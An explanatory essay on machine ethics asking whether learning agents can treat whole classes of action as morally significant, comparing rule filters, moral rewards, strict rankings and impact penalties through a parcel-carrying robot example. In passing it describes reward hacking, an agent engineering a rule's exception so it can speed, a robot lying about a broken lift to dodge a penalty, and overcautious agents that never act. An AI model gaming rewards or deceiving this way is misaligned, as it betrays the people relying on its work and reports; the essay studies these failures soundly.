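# Can an artificial agent learn that kinds of action are morally significant? Built-in ethical constraints and learning from consequences

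## What does it mean for an agent to learn that a kind of action matters morally?

Machine ethics is the study of how to give artificial agents ethical principles, or a way of finding such principles, so that they act acceptably without a person checking each decision. An agent is any system that takes in its situation and chooses what to do, such as a warehouse robot or a program that approves loans. Engineers usually build an agent for a task and measure how well it performs that task, but people expect ethical requirements to hold whatever the task is. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) argues that moral training is harder than ordinary training partly because moral preferences are general and abstract, and should apply across the variety of situations an agent might meet.

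A domain-general constraint is a requirement that applies to an agent in every task and setting. If a designer supplies one before the agent starts to learn, it is a built-in constraint. An agent can also learn from consequences, changing how it acts because its earlier actions had good or bad results for others. A class of actions shares some feature, such as deceiving someone or damaging others' property, though its members may look quite different from one another. The question is whether an agent that has some built-in constraints and also learns from consequences can come to treat a whole class of actions as morally significant, and whether it still does so when its task changes.

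### A robot that carries goods

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a shared workshop, from the door to a bench. The short route takes four steps but crosses a corner where a potter leaves bowls to dry, and the robot's wheels break some of them. The long route takes ten steps and breaks nothing.

Engineers often train such a robot by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error. The state is the situation as the robot represents it, including its position, its load and perhaps the position of the bowls. An action is a move the robot can make, and its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. The reward function assigns a number to each outcome or action, and the robot learns to maximise the total over time. *Background knowledge and State of the Art*, a thesis chapter on machine ethics, explains that nobody tells the learner which action was correct. The learner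 receives only the number and has to find out which actions bring the most reward by trying them repeatedly.

Suppose the robot earns 20 points for a delivery and loses 1 for each step, so the short route brings 16 points and the long route 10. The reward function doesn't include the bowls, so the robot learns to drive over them. The designer can respond by adding a moral reward, which is a reward or penalty, separate from the task reward, that reflects how an action affects others or whether it breaks a norm. If the moral reward subtracts 10 points for each trip that breaks someone's property, the short route brings only 6.

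Q-learning, a common algorithm, shows how the robot's behaviour changes. The robot keeps a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, and revises it after every attempt:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that follows, and the "max" term is the value of the best action in that state. The factor γ sets how much later rewards count, and α sets how far one new result moves the old estimate. The arithmetic is shorter if each route is a single action that ends the trip, so that the term for the next state drops out, and if α is one half. The robot has already learned values of 16 for the short route and 10 for the long route when the designer switches on the penalty. One trip over the bowls lowers the value of the short route from 16 to 11, and a second lowers it to 8.5. That is less than 10, so the robot changes to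 the long route.

This is model-free learning, in which the robot stores a value for each action based on past results and does not predict what the action will cause this time. In model-based learning, the robot learns how the world responds to its actions and chooses actions by their predicted results. *Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) bases a theory of human morality on this distinction. In the workshop, the distinction starts to matter when the potter clears the bowls away. A model-free robot whose state records only its own position keeps avoiding the empty corner, because the stored value of 8.5 does not change until the robot tries the short route again. A model-based robot that detects the change predicts that nothing will break and takes the short route. But if the reward function leaves out breakage, the model-based robot drives over bowls even when it accurately predicts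 that they will break.

### Three achievements

The robot now takes the longer route. An observer might say it has learned that breaking other people's things matters, but that could mean any of three achievements, some much greater than others.

The smallest is *case avoidance*, in which the agent avoids the cases on which its designers trained it. We can show this by putting the robot back in the same workshop and watching which way it goes, but many different policies would pass this test. The robot may have learned to avoid bowls, to avoid that corner, or to turn right at the door. Moving the bowls onto the long route separates these possibilities, since a robot that has learned only to avoid the corner will drive over them.

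*Class avoidance* means that the agent avoids new members of the class in new tasks. It is a form of transfer, the use in a new task or setting of something learned in another. Soaking a rug while mopping, overwriting a colleague's design file and leaving a freezer door open all damage what belongs to someone else, though none of them looks much like cracking a bowl. Suppose the workshop's owner sets the robot to mop the floor, and the fastest pattern ruins a rug. The robot shows class avoidance only if it spares the rug on the first occasion, before any penalty for rugs. If it ruins three rugs and then stops, it has learned one more case. The careful pattern must also put the robot at some disadvantage, such as taking longer, or the robot may simply be doing what is convenient. The robot must also discriminate, because one that keeps away from every object has become overcautious rather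 than learned the class. A good test therefore pairs situations that look alike but differ in the feature that matters, such as a rug in use and an identical rug that its owner has thrown out.

The largest achievement is *reason-based avoidance*, in which the agent treats membership of the class as a moral reason, apart from any penalty. Removing the penalty and seeing whether the robot goes back to the short route is an unreliable test, because the Q-learner of the last few paragraphs can pass it by accident. Since it no longer takes the short route, it gets no evidence that the penalty has gone, and the low value stays in its table. A better test gives the agent that evidence, for example by letting a model-based robot learn that nobody records breakages at night. If damage affected its choices only through the expected penalty, it will drive over the bowls after dark. An agent that treats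 the damage itself as a reason should ignore whatever bears only on being caught, but respond to whatever bears on the damage, such as the potter's permission or an injured person lying on the far side of the bowls. Reporting a bowl it broke by accident would be further evidence of reason-based avoidance, and stronger evidence if reporting brings a penalty.

Some philosophers would say that even all of this together is not enough. In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, Wallach, Franklin and Allen expect the objection that a computational agent cannot really reflect on morality because it lacks autonomy or will in Kant's sense. Much of machine ethics has gone ahead without answering this objection. In *Artificial morality* (2005), Allen, Smit and Wallach described designing agents that act "as if they are moral agents" as a principal goal of the field. In *Morality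 and Artificial Intelligence* (2010), an interview about the book he wrote with Wendell Wallach, Allen distinguishes operational morality from functional morality. Under operational morality, the designers foresee the situations and fix the acceptable behaviour in advance. This can be enough for a machine in a closed environment with few options, where case avoidance would be sufficient. Under functional morality, the machine has to detect the ethically relevant features of a situation and choose accordingly. A robot that carries parcels one day and mops the next needs functional morality.

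The philosopher James Moor set a stricter standard. In a passage that *Background knowledge and State of the Art* quotes, he describes "explicit ethical agents" as acting "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". They identify ethical information in a variety of situations and can work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict. Moor reserves consciousness, intentionality and free will for a further category, the full ethical agent, so his scheme lets us ask whether a robot acts on a moral reason without first deciding whether it is conscious.

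### Rules from above, learning from below

Wallach, Allen and their co-workers sorted the methods for building such agents into top-down approaches, bottom-up approaches and combinations of the two, and most later writers have kept their terms. By their definition, the designer in a top-down approach starts from an ethical theory or a set of rules, such as Kant's theory, utilitarianism or the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's science fiction, and works out what algorithms would implement it. In a bottom-up approach, the designer may use a theory to specify what the system should achieve, but the way to achieve it has to be found through evolution, development or learning. For example, a carrying robot could be given a rule against damaging other people's property (top-down) or learn from a long record of the potter's complaints (bottom-up).

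Rules have the advantage of making an agent's ethical commitments explicit, and Allen notes that they can also be used to explain a decision afterwards. Designers can sometimes prove mathematically that an agent will stay within its rules. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* defends rules partly on these grounds, arguing that people can more easily predict and inspect a machine built this way.

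Fixed rules are hard to write so that they cover every case. Tennant and colleagues note that nobody has yet defined "harm" in Asimov's rule against harming a human being for a robot in an open-ended environment, because harm means different things in different places. "Damage" is also hard to define, since it is unclear whether a scuffed floor or a newspaper with a wheel mark on it counts. Even a perfect definition would not be enough, because a good agent sometimes has to break a good rule. Allen's example is "never borrow a tool without asking", which it may be acceptable or even obligatory to break. Rules can also conflict. In one of Asimov's stories, a robot stands motionless while its human colleagues are in danger, because any movement makes it more likely to violate one law or another. Ranking the rules would end the deadlock, but people disagree about the ranking. According to Wallach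 and colleagues, all of these theories also require knowledge of human psychology and of the effects of actions, and an estimate of when the agent has enough information to act. A fixed set of rules also does not adapt when the situation is unfamiliar or when a society's views change.

Learning deals with several of these problems. A learner can respond to situations that nobody described to it, and it can pick up preferences that people hold but have never managed to write down. But Tennant and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning needs a great deal of experience even in simple environments, and the carrying robot would break bowls while gaining it. The designer can train it in a simulation instead, but the simulated workshop may differ from the real one in some way that matters. The robot may also find a way to earn a high reward that the designer never intended, which researchers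 call reward hacking. For instance, if the penalty depends on complaints, the robot receives no penalty for breaking the bowls of a potter who is on holiday.

Another difficulty with learning from human behaviour is that people do not always behave well. *Background knowledge and State of the Art* mentions drivers who speed and people who act out of spite or jealousy, whose behaviour could end up in a dataset of supposedly ethical conduct. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson object in principle to concluding what an agent should do from what people are observed to value, because this derives an "ought" from an "is".

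These complaints concern different achievements. The coverage problem and reward hacking directly threaten class avoidance, because the author of the rules cannot list every member of the class and the learner meets only some of them. The objection that an "ought" cannot be derived from an "is" concerns what would make the lesson correct. Even if a robot trained on the habits of considerate people avoided damage very reliably, that objection would remain.

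### Mixtures

Each approach is roughly strong where the other is weak, so many writers recommend combining them. Tennant and colleagues replace the old division with a continuum. They place systems towards the rule-based end if a program removes forbidden actions before a learner chooses among the rest. They place Constitutional AI, which trains a language model on feedback from a model that follows written principles, further towards learning. Agents that learn from a moral reward based on an ethical theory come in between. They found that most existing work sat at the two extremes, and in a later talk Tennant still held that neither extreme had succeeded on its own. The carrying robot with its 10-point penalty belongs in the middle, because its designer decided beforehand that damage counts and the robot learned what to do about it.

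Allen describes a mixed system that works on two timescales. Trained reactions guide it in the moment, because no agent has time to compute all the consequences of an action. Afterwards, it evaluates what happened against its principles. If a robot finds out the next day that it broke something, it should retrain its reactions or revise the principle. Allen admitted in 2010 that this was a very hard problem, and perhaps the point where the project becomes science fiction.

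*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that combining the two approaches in this way has practical advantages as a teaching strategy but is not genuine ethical reasoning. This is a serious objection to a claim of reason-based avoidance, but a much weaker one to a claim of class avoidance, which may require only a good teaching strategy. Kim and colleagues propose a different hybrid that uses both ethical reasoning and empirical observation, and they use formal logic to state principles from deontology, the ethics of duties.

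### An early proposal: five ethical imperatives

Bugaj and Goertzel, in *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, put forward a version of the mixed idea in 2007. Their subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with roughly the intelligence of a person, and they asked what principles an early machine of this kind should follow and how people could teach them. They began with the Golden Rule, to treat others as you would have them treat you, and found it hard to apply at the right level of abstraction. Taken literally, it would tell parents not to clean a baby, since they do not want the baby to clean them. Kant's categorical imperative is more precise, but they thought it unusable as literally stated in everyday life. It is also poor for teaching, because an onlooker may be unable to work out from someone's behaviour which principle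 that person had in mind. Their answer was a set of five goals:

1. The imitability imperative, their version of the Golden Rule: act so that you would welcome others directly imitating your actions in directly comparable contexts.
2. The comprehensibility imperative: act so that others can understand the principles behind your actions.
3. Experiential groundedness: do not expect an agent to follow an ethical principle unless it has "many examples of the principle-in-action in its own direct or observational experience".
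4. The categorical imperative: act on principles "that you would be happy to see implemented as universal laws".
5. Logical coherence: the principles in an ethical system should fit together reasonably well, and perhaps even emerge naturally from one another.

The first four imperatives apply to individual principles, while logical coherence applies to the whole system of principles. Bugaj and Goertzel considered it essentially impossible to satisfy all five at once, so they treated ethical behaviour as balancing several objectives whose weights shift with the context. They also intended people to follow the imperatives when dealing with the machine, partly because a machine that learns by imitation would copy its teachers' hypocrisy.

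Experiential groundedness is the imperative that connects rules with learning. An agent that has to judge a new situation needs earlier situations to compare it with, which abstract principles alone do not provide. Bugaj and Goertzel doubted that built-in rules would last in any case, since "any learning system quickly diverges from its initial state". They wanted the trainee to face real situations that call for a moral judgement, and its teachers to reward or reproach it for what it decides. For the carrying robot, a rule against damaging property should therefore come with many occasions on which the robot, or someone it observes, spares or breaks an object and others respond.

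Bugaj and Goertzel held that ethical judgement depends so much on context that nobody can effectively separate it from the rest of an agent's thinking. If so, the robot's separate moral penalty, a distinct term for damage in its reward function, would look artificial. Their essay is short and, as they acknowledge, more qualitative than technical, with no algorithm or experiment. A robot that the potter has scolded forty times has plenty of grounding about bowls, but Bugaj and Goertzel don't say how many rugs and design files it must also encounter, or how varied they must be, before it can apply the principle to a freezer door.

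## How can a designer build ethical constraints into a learning agent?

A designer who already knows that a robot should not break other people's things can impose that requirement in two ways. A supervisor, a separate program that checks actions against a set of norms, can remove forbidden actions before the robot chooses. Or the designer can allow every action and rely on a moral reward, such as the robot's 10-point penalty for breakages. The two methods have different problems when every option is bad, or when the task's reward is larger than the designer expected.

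### Removing forbidden actions

A supervisor needs its norms in a form that a program can reason with. Deontic logic, the logic of obligations, permissions and prohibitions, provides such a form, and its defeasible versions allow norms to have exceptions. A regulative norm forbids, permits or requires something, such as "do not damage other people's property". A constitutive norm states what counts as what, such as "driving over a bowl counts as damaging it". In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on agents that learn to follow norms, Alcaraz (2026) gives the example that leaving a shop with an unpaid item counts as stealing unless the person is the manager.

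Emery Neufeld and co-authors designed a supervisor that sits between the environment and the learner. At each step it receives the agent's observations and the list of possible actions, works out which actions are legal, and passes only those to the learner, which picks the one with the highest value for its task. Before any penalty, the carrying robot has learned values of 16 for the short route and 10 for the long one. The supervisor derives that the short route damages the potter's bowls and removes it, so the robot takes the long route even though the short one still has the higher value in its table. If the potter clears the corner and the supervisor can detect this, the short route becomes available again at once.

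Sometimes every available action breaks a norm. Suppose the robot is in a narrow passage with one bowl in front of it and a tray of twenty behind, and standing still would block a fire exit, which another norm forbids. The supervisor then needs a "lesser evil" rule, such as allowing only the actions that break the fewest norms. Here each action breaks one norm, so that rule treats breaking one bowl the same as breaking twenty unless the designer adds weights or a ranking. Alcaraz also points out that the learner has been tracking only its task reward. It has no experience of what forbidden actions lead to, so it may choose badly among them.

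A filter of this kind can also allow a harmless action that makes later harm unavoidable. Suppose the long route includes a goods lift that opens only onto the potter's corner. Entering the lift breaks nothing, so the supervisor allows it, but the agent then cannot get out without breaking bowls. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), make the same criticism of "ethical governors", which judge each action without considering the sequence it belongs to.

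### Issuing penalties during training

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, moved the supervisor into training. The supervisor translates the current state and the norms that apply there into defeasible deontic logic and passes them to a theorem prover, a program that derives what follows from given premises. If the prover's conclusions show a violation, the learner receives a punishment. The designer therefore doesn't have to decide by hand which actions to punish in each state.

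The learner now keeps two tables of values. One table, Q_R, holds the task reward it expects from each action, and the other, Q_V, holds the violations it expects. The second table follows the same kind of update as ordinary Q-learning:

Q_V(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_V(s, a) + α [v + max Q_V(s′, a′)]

Here v is −1 if the last action violated a norm and 0 otherwise. In the goods lift example, the value of −1 for driving out over a bowl passes back, after some trips, to the action of entering the lift, so the robot learns to stay out of it. The formula omits the discount factor γ, as Alcaraz advises for tasks that end, so that a distant violation the agent can no longer avoid counts as much as an immediate one.

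The disadvantage is that the learner has to commit real or simulated violations before it can avoid them, whereas the filter protects the bowls starting with the first trip.

Neufeld reports that the method worked with several techniques for balancing two objectives, regardless of the size of the punishment. One of these techniques gives avoiding violations strict priority over task reward. The robot then compares violation values only with one another, so the routes rank in the same order whether the punishment is 1 or 100. If a designer instead adds the two rewards together, the size of the punishment matters a great deal.

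### Ethical embedding

Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, add an ethical reward to the agent's individual reward and prove that the result is safe under stated conditions. In the first of the method's two steps, reward specification, the designer defines the individual reward for the task and the ethical reward for moral conduct. The ethical reward has two parts because they hold that moral judgement has two dimensions. The normative part concerns what an agent must or must not do, and the evaluative part concerns how praiseworthy an action is, which allows for actions that are good but go beyond duty, such as charity.

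In their running example, a game about civility, an agent on its way to work finds garbage blocking the path. It can throw the garbage aside, which is quick but may hit another agent nearby, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. A policy counts as ethical if it always respects the norms and acts in the most praiseworthy way possible, so the agent should learn to use the bin.

The second step, ethical embedding, turns the two rewards into one:

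R = R_0 + w (R_N + R_E)

R_0 is the individual reward, R_N and R_E are the normative and evaluative parts of the ethical reward, and w is a weight. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) restates the requirement that w must make every policy that is optimal for the combined reward also optimal for the ethical objective. The algorithm sets w to the smallest value that guarantees this. An ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning can then learn the policy, since it receives only a single reward.

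The calculation is short enough to do by hand for the carrying robot. Suppose that on an ordinary job the short route earns 10 in task reward and breaks two bowls, for a moral score of −2. The detour earns 7 and breaks nothing, for a score of 0. The combined totals are 10 − 2w for the short route and 7 for the detour, so the detour wins only if

10 − 2w < 7, which means w > 1.5.

At a weight of exactly 1.5, the two routes tie and an optimal robot might take either, so the weight has to be larger. The designer chooses 2 to leave a margin. The short route now totals 6 and the other route totals 7, so the robot spares the bowls.

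Then the workshop starts taking urgent orders that pay double. The short route now earns 20 and the detour 14, while the bowls and the moral scores stay the same. The robot will take the detour only if 20 − 2w < 14, or w > 3. With the old weight of 2, the short route totals 16 against 14, so the robot drives over the bowls. Nobody has changed the ethical reward, and the robot has learned correctly from it. But the weight fixes how much extra delivery reward outweighs driving over the bowls, and the urgent orders have raised the short route's advantage above that amount.

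More generally, each unethical policy can be compared with the ethical policy that has the best task reward. For every unethical policy, the weight must exceed its advantage in task reward divided by its moral shortfall. Slight wrongs can therefore need larger weights than serious ones. If the ordinary job also had a middle route that earned 9 and broke one bowl, deterring the robot from it would require w > 2, although it does half the damage of the short route. A route that earned 8 and broke one bowl in every ten trips would have an expected moral score of only −0.1 and would require w > 10.

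Alcaraz notes that if the task reward has no upper limit, even an enormous penalty weight chosen at the start can't guarantee that the agent will never find a violation worth committing. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation doesn't work either, because an agent whose reward was negative would gain by breaking a norm, and a second violation would bring no further penalty.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues avoid the difficulty by calculating a new weight for each environment. Their guarantee is therefore sound, but only for that environment. It also assumes that ethical behaviour is possible there and that the ethical reward is correct. The robot on urgent orders is in a new environment, so someone has to notice this and recalculate the weight.

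The same research group has widened the guarantee over several years. A first version appeared in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez later extended it to environments in which several agents learn at once. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) handle several moral values together, using an algorithm that draws on linear programming, a standard method for optimising under constraints. They illustrate it with an autonomous vehicle that has to balance safety, comfort and achievement (the vehicle's own objective). The vehicle learned different behaviour depending on how they ordered the three. In an artificial environment, they also measured how the amount of computation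 needed for the guarantee changes as the number of values increases. The amount of computation matters more if the designer has to repeat the calculation for every new task.

### Ranking moral reward above task reward

There is no exchange rate between the two rewards if the agent never adds them. Under a strict, or *lexicographic*, ranking, it first keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then uses the task reward to choose among those. On the ordinary job, the robot compares −2 with 0, discards the short route, and takes the detour. It does the same on the urgent job, because the comparison is still −2 with 0 however large the task reward is.

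Svegliato and colleagues reach a similar result by a different method. Their agent follows the policy that performs the task best among those that satisfy a moral principle. They object to blending ethics into the task objective partly because a small change in the objective can cause a large change in behaviour. They tested their method in simulated driving and in a study with experts in planning and robotics. The experts made fewer errors and needed less time with this method than when they modified the decision model directly.

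Strict constraints reduce the value an agent can achieve, a loss that Svegliato and colleagues call the price of morality. They define it as the largest difference, over all states, between the value of the best policy overall and the value of the best moral policy. If we count only the choice of route, the carrying robot's price of morality is 3 on an ordinary job and 6 on an urgent one, and it can rise further. Sometimes no policy satisfies the principle, and the developer has to reconsider the task or the principle.

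Strict ranking also gives tiny risks the same priority as certain damage. Alcaraz illustrates this with three actions. The first has no expected violations and a task value of 10, the second has 0.2 expected violations and a value of 15, and the third has one expected violation and a value of 20. An agent using strict ranking takes the first, however small the risk in the second. If every trip carries some chance of an accident, the carrying robot could end up never leaving the door. Estimation errors can have the same effect, because two equal actions may have learned values of 0.999 and 0.998, which leads the agent to discard the second.

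His remedy is a tolerance margin. With a margin of 0.3, the agent considers every action whose violation value is within 0.3 of the best, then picks the one with the highest task reward, which is the second action. The margin is another number that somebody has to choose, but it is measured in violations, so doubling the task reward doesn't change it. However, the agent applies the margin at every choice, so small allowances can add up over a long trip.

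A ranking can also fail because it leaves out a norm. If an injured person needs a bandage from the other end of the workshop and the designer has classed all fetching as "task", the robot will go round the bowls while the person waits. The designer has to include helping the injured as a norm and rank it above protecting crockery.

### Morality Chains

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides a formal way to write such a ranking and a set of tests for agents meant to follow it. Each norm has four parts: a label for the behaviour it concerns, a function that measures how far a policy shows that behaviour, a number for the norm's strength, and a marker for whether it prescribes or prohibits the behaviour. No two norms may have the same strength, and ordering them from strongest to weakest produces a Morality Chain.

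One of their scenarios is a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for people on the track. If the agent does nothing, five people die. If it flips a switch, the trolley kills three others. If it pushes a bystander onto the track, only the bystander dies. One norm prohibits harm in general and scores a policy by the number of deaths divided by five. The other prohibits causing harm by a personal act such as pushing.

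Weights that increase steeply with rank combine the chain into a single score between 0 and 1. The weakest norm has weight 1. To get each stronger norm's weight, add 1 to the sum of all the weights below it, then divide the total by β, the smallest difference in a norm's score that the designer considers significant. With β at 0.01, the stronger of two norms has weight (1 + 1)/0.01 = 200, and a third norm above it would have weight 20,200.

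If the ban on personal harm ranks first, flipping the switch scores (200 × 1 + 1 × 0.4)/201, or about 0.997, doing nothing scores about 0.995, and pushing scores about 0.004. If general harm ranks first, pushing scores about 0.80, flipping the switch 0.40, and doing nothing almost 0. The designer has to decide which order is right, because the formalism doesn't determine it. Fixed weights are safer here than in the robot's combined reward because every norm's score lies between 0 and 1 and the task reward is not part of the sum, so doubling the reward for reaching the goal changes nothing. The weaker norm can still override the stronger one when two actions differ on the stronger norm by less than the chosen resolution. A difference of 0.001 on the stronger norm, for example, adds only 0.2 to the weighted sum, so a difference of more than 0.2 on the weaker norm outweighs it.

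MoralityGym consists of 98 small environments built on dilemmas like this one. By default the agent loses 1 point per step, gains 100 for reaching its goal and loses 100 if it comes to harm, while a separate signal records moral costs. Rosen and colleagues tried methods from safe reinforcement learning, in which agents maximise reward while keeping specified costs under a limit. They report that these methods showed important limitations, so it is evidently harder to get an agent to follow a ranking than to write the ranking down precisely.

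### The Pinocchio pipeline

Real norms have exceptions, and people disagree about them. Alcaraz built a supervisor called π-NoCCHIO to account for both. The learner uses a later design by Neufeld, with separate tables for task reward and norm violations. The supervisor contains a model of each interested party, such as a taxi company and the police, and these models supply arguments about whether a norm applies.

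A self-driving taxi has stopped on a city street to pick up a passenger. The supervisor turns the raw state into facts: the vehicle is a taxi, it is on the road, and there is a car park nearby. The parties' models turn these facts into arguments. A norm forbids stopping on the road. The company's argument that the vehicle is a taxi attacks the norm, and the police argument about the car park attacks the company's argument. The supervisor then computes which arguments survive. Nothing defeats the police argument, so the exception for taxis fails and the norm stands. Because the taxi has stopped, the learner receives −1. If the arguments end in a deadlock, the supervisor uses a ranking of the parties to decide, and if that fails, it records no violation.

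The experiments used a taxi on a ten-by-ten grid, with norms against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. After two million training steps, the strictly ranked agent committed no violations and earned 77 of the 79 points possible within the norms. In a variant with different rewards, it reached the lawful maximum of 140.5. In another layout, an agent with a tolerance of one violation cut across a strip of pavement and earned more than the strict one. These are good results, but the world is tiny and has only three norms, all of which the agent encountered in training.

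In the variant with different rewards, the agent learned to exploit an exception in the rules. The rules excused speeding when the taxi was running late with a passenger, and the model treated any evening trip with a passenger as late, so the agent waited until evening in order to drive fast. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance*. The agent never violates the norm, because it arranges for the exception to apply. In a similar case from Neufeld's work, a version of Pac-Man forbids eating ghosts except in self-defence near an orange one, which gives the player a reason to look for orange ghosts. A carrying robot allowed to cross the potter's corner when late would have a reason to delay at the door until it was late.

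The proposed remedy tracks whether the agent itself caused the exception. The agent counts as responsible if another available action would have made the exception less likely. Its first priority is then to avoid violations, its second is to avoid breaching norms that it disabled itself, and its third is to earn task reward. This can be too harsh, since waiting for a crowd at a busy stop may be a good reason for a tram to run late. A more permissive version excuses the agent if it was pursuing another legitimate goal, but the designer then has to specify which states count as goals.

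### Who decides what counts as damage?

Ranking solves the problem of choosing a weight, but the agent can still miss a violation if the designer hasn't specified that an action counts as one. In the mopping example, say the fast pattern, which ruins the rug, earns a task reward of 12 and the careful one earns 9. The norm against damaging other people's property still applies, but the designer wrote the constitutive norms for a carrying robot, and none of them counts soaking a rug as damage. A filter therefore allows both patterns. With a weighted moral reward, the totals are 12 + 0w and 9 + 0w, so the fast pattern scores higher whatever the weight. With a strict ranking, the two patterns tie on violations, and the task reward decides between them. The robot ruins the rug under all three methods, even though each works as designed.

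Every method above requires someone to describe the ethical constraints first. In a Morality Chain, the designer specifies both the pattern of behaviour and the function that measures it. Svegliato and colleagues have the developer supply an "ethical context", which in their simplest framework is a list of forbidden states. The guarantee of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues applies only after someone has written the ethical reward, and Alcaraz acknowledges that users of his supervisor often have to write the norms by hand.

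A designer can reduce the work by writing more general rules. Alcaraz suggests treating milk and bread alike as "items", so that one norm against stealing covers both. Similarly, "an object that belongs to someone else ends up in worse condition" would cover bowls, rugs and perhaps design files. But the robot's state must then include facts about ownership and condition, so a mopping robot that represents only its position and the dirt on the floor can't apply the rule.

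Alcaraz mentions that a classifier or a large language model could extract some of the missing facts from images, sound or text, though this takes more computing. This could extend a constraint to cases that nobody listed, and it is probably the most promising way to strengthen a supervisor. But class avoidance would then depend on whether the classifier recognises a soaked rug as damaged. The proofs about the learner take that judgement as given, so they don't protect against the classifier's mistakes.

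A designer could also extract norms from records of how people behave. The thesis includes an algorithm that finds the exceptions to a norm in such data, but someone has to supply the norm first. Methods that infer the norm itself have trouble distinguishing duties from conveniences. For example, people take the lift to the tenth floor because it is easier, not because a rule forbids the stairs. If the environment has no meaningful labels, these methods produce norms of the form "if you visited state x, you ought to visit state y", which would be useless in another workshop.

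A supervisor that filters actions has a clear advantage when the task changes, because the owner can update it without retraining the robot. If the owner adds the line "soaking a rug counts as damaging it", the robot will spare the next rug, provided that the supervisor can detect rugs. The π-NoCCHIO learner no longer needs its supervisor after training, and Alcaraz then removes the supervisor to keep the parties' information private. He allows a person to switch some of the trained norms on or off afterwards, but an agent cannot follow a norm it has never trained with. Both methods therefore require someone to anticipate the specific harm, such as soaking a rug. Impact measures are meant to avoid this by penalising any change to the world beyond what the task requires, without a list of which changes are bad.

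## Can a constraint be stated without naming the task?

An impact measure has to compare the world after an action with the world as it would otherwise have been. Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and co-authors proposed in 2018, compares the states that an agent can still bring about in each. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) summarizes the idea as a penalty for making states unreachable. If the carrying robot breaks the bowls while crossing the potter's corner, it can no longer reach any state in which they are whole, so it is penalized even though nobody has told it that bowls matter. If it pushes a crate aside, the penalty is small because it can push the crate back.

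In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) point out that this method computes reachability between every pair of states. A workshop with a million states has a trillion such pairs.

### Attainable utility preservation

Their own proposal, attainable utility preservation (AUP), replaces states with goals. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions besides the one for its task. The agent doesn't have to pursue these auxiliary goals. It only learns how well it could pursue each of them, and it pays a penalty when an action changes that ability. In the form that takes an average, the agent maximises

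R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · (1/n) Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Here R(s, a) is the task reward, n is the number of auxiliary goals and ∅ means doing nothing. Q_i(s, a) is the total reward for goal i that the agent could collect by taking action a now and then pursuing only goal i. λ is the weight on the penalty.

Suppose the carrying robot's auxiliary goals are sweeping the floor, stacking the potter's bowls on a shelf and sorting parcels. We again treat each route as a single action and set λ to 3.

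| Option | Sweeping | Stacking bowls | Sorting | Average change | Task reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route | 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 10 − 3 × 2 = 4 |
| Detour | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1/3 | 7 | 7 − 3 × 1/3 = 6 |

The short route destroys the robot's ability to stack bowls. The detour scores better because it only leaves the robot farther from the bowls, which lowers that ability from 6 to 5.

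The same penalty can protect the rug in the mopping task, which none of the methods protected. Suppose the task rewards are still 12 for the fast pattern and 9 for the careful one, and one of three auxiliary goals needs a dry rug. Soaking the rug lowers that goal's value from 6 to 0 and doesn't affect the others, so the fast pattern scores 12 − 6 = 6 and the careful one scores 9. The robot therefore avoids soaking the rug even the first time, without a written norm about rugs. It still has to perceive the rug's condition, as it would with a written norm.

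The designer doesn't have to choose the goals carefully. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and in one of their test environments five were enough to prevent the side effect. They argue that this works because the ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to achieve others. Spilled paint hinders every goal that needs a clean floor, probably including the one the designer should have specified but didn't.

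The weight λ still depends on the task. If urgent orders double the task rewards to 20 and 14, the short route scores 20 − 6 = 14 and the detour 14 − 1 = 13, so the robot breaks the bowls. Turner and colleagues prove that multiplying λ by the same factor as the task reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Doubling λ to 6 gives the short route 8 and the detour 12, so the robot takes the detour. As with the weights on moral rewards, somebody has to notice that the task rewards have changed.

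### What the penalty misses

A robot that arrives late can avoid a deduction of 2 points by blaming a lift that was in fact working. The three auxiliary goals stay at 4, 6 and 5 whether the robot lies or does nothing, so the average change is 0 and the lie incurs no penalty at any weight. Reading the potter's letters and putting them back would also incur no penalty. The robot would be penalised for lying if the potter was likely to find out and lock it in a cupboard, where it could pursue none of its goals, but that would teach it to avoid only the lies that people detect.

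The penalty also doesn't account for permission. Even if the owner has thrown the rug out, soaking it lowers the robot's ability to do things that need a dry rug, so the robot takes the slow pattern to protect it. It therefore fails the paired test for class avoidance. AUP tracks the robot's own options, which often shrink when it damages something but are only a rough guide to what other people have lost.

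A designer who wants honesty therefore has to specify it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends AUP to agents that cannot observe the whole state, by comparing the auxiliary values they expect before and after an action. Its design for a corrigible agent, one that lets people correct it or shut it down, ranks low impact fourth of five terms. Truthfulness has its own term, which is +1 if everything the assistant says is true and −1 otherwise.

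### Compared with what?

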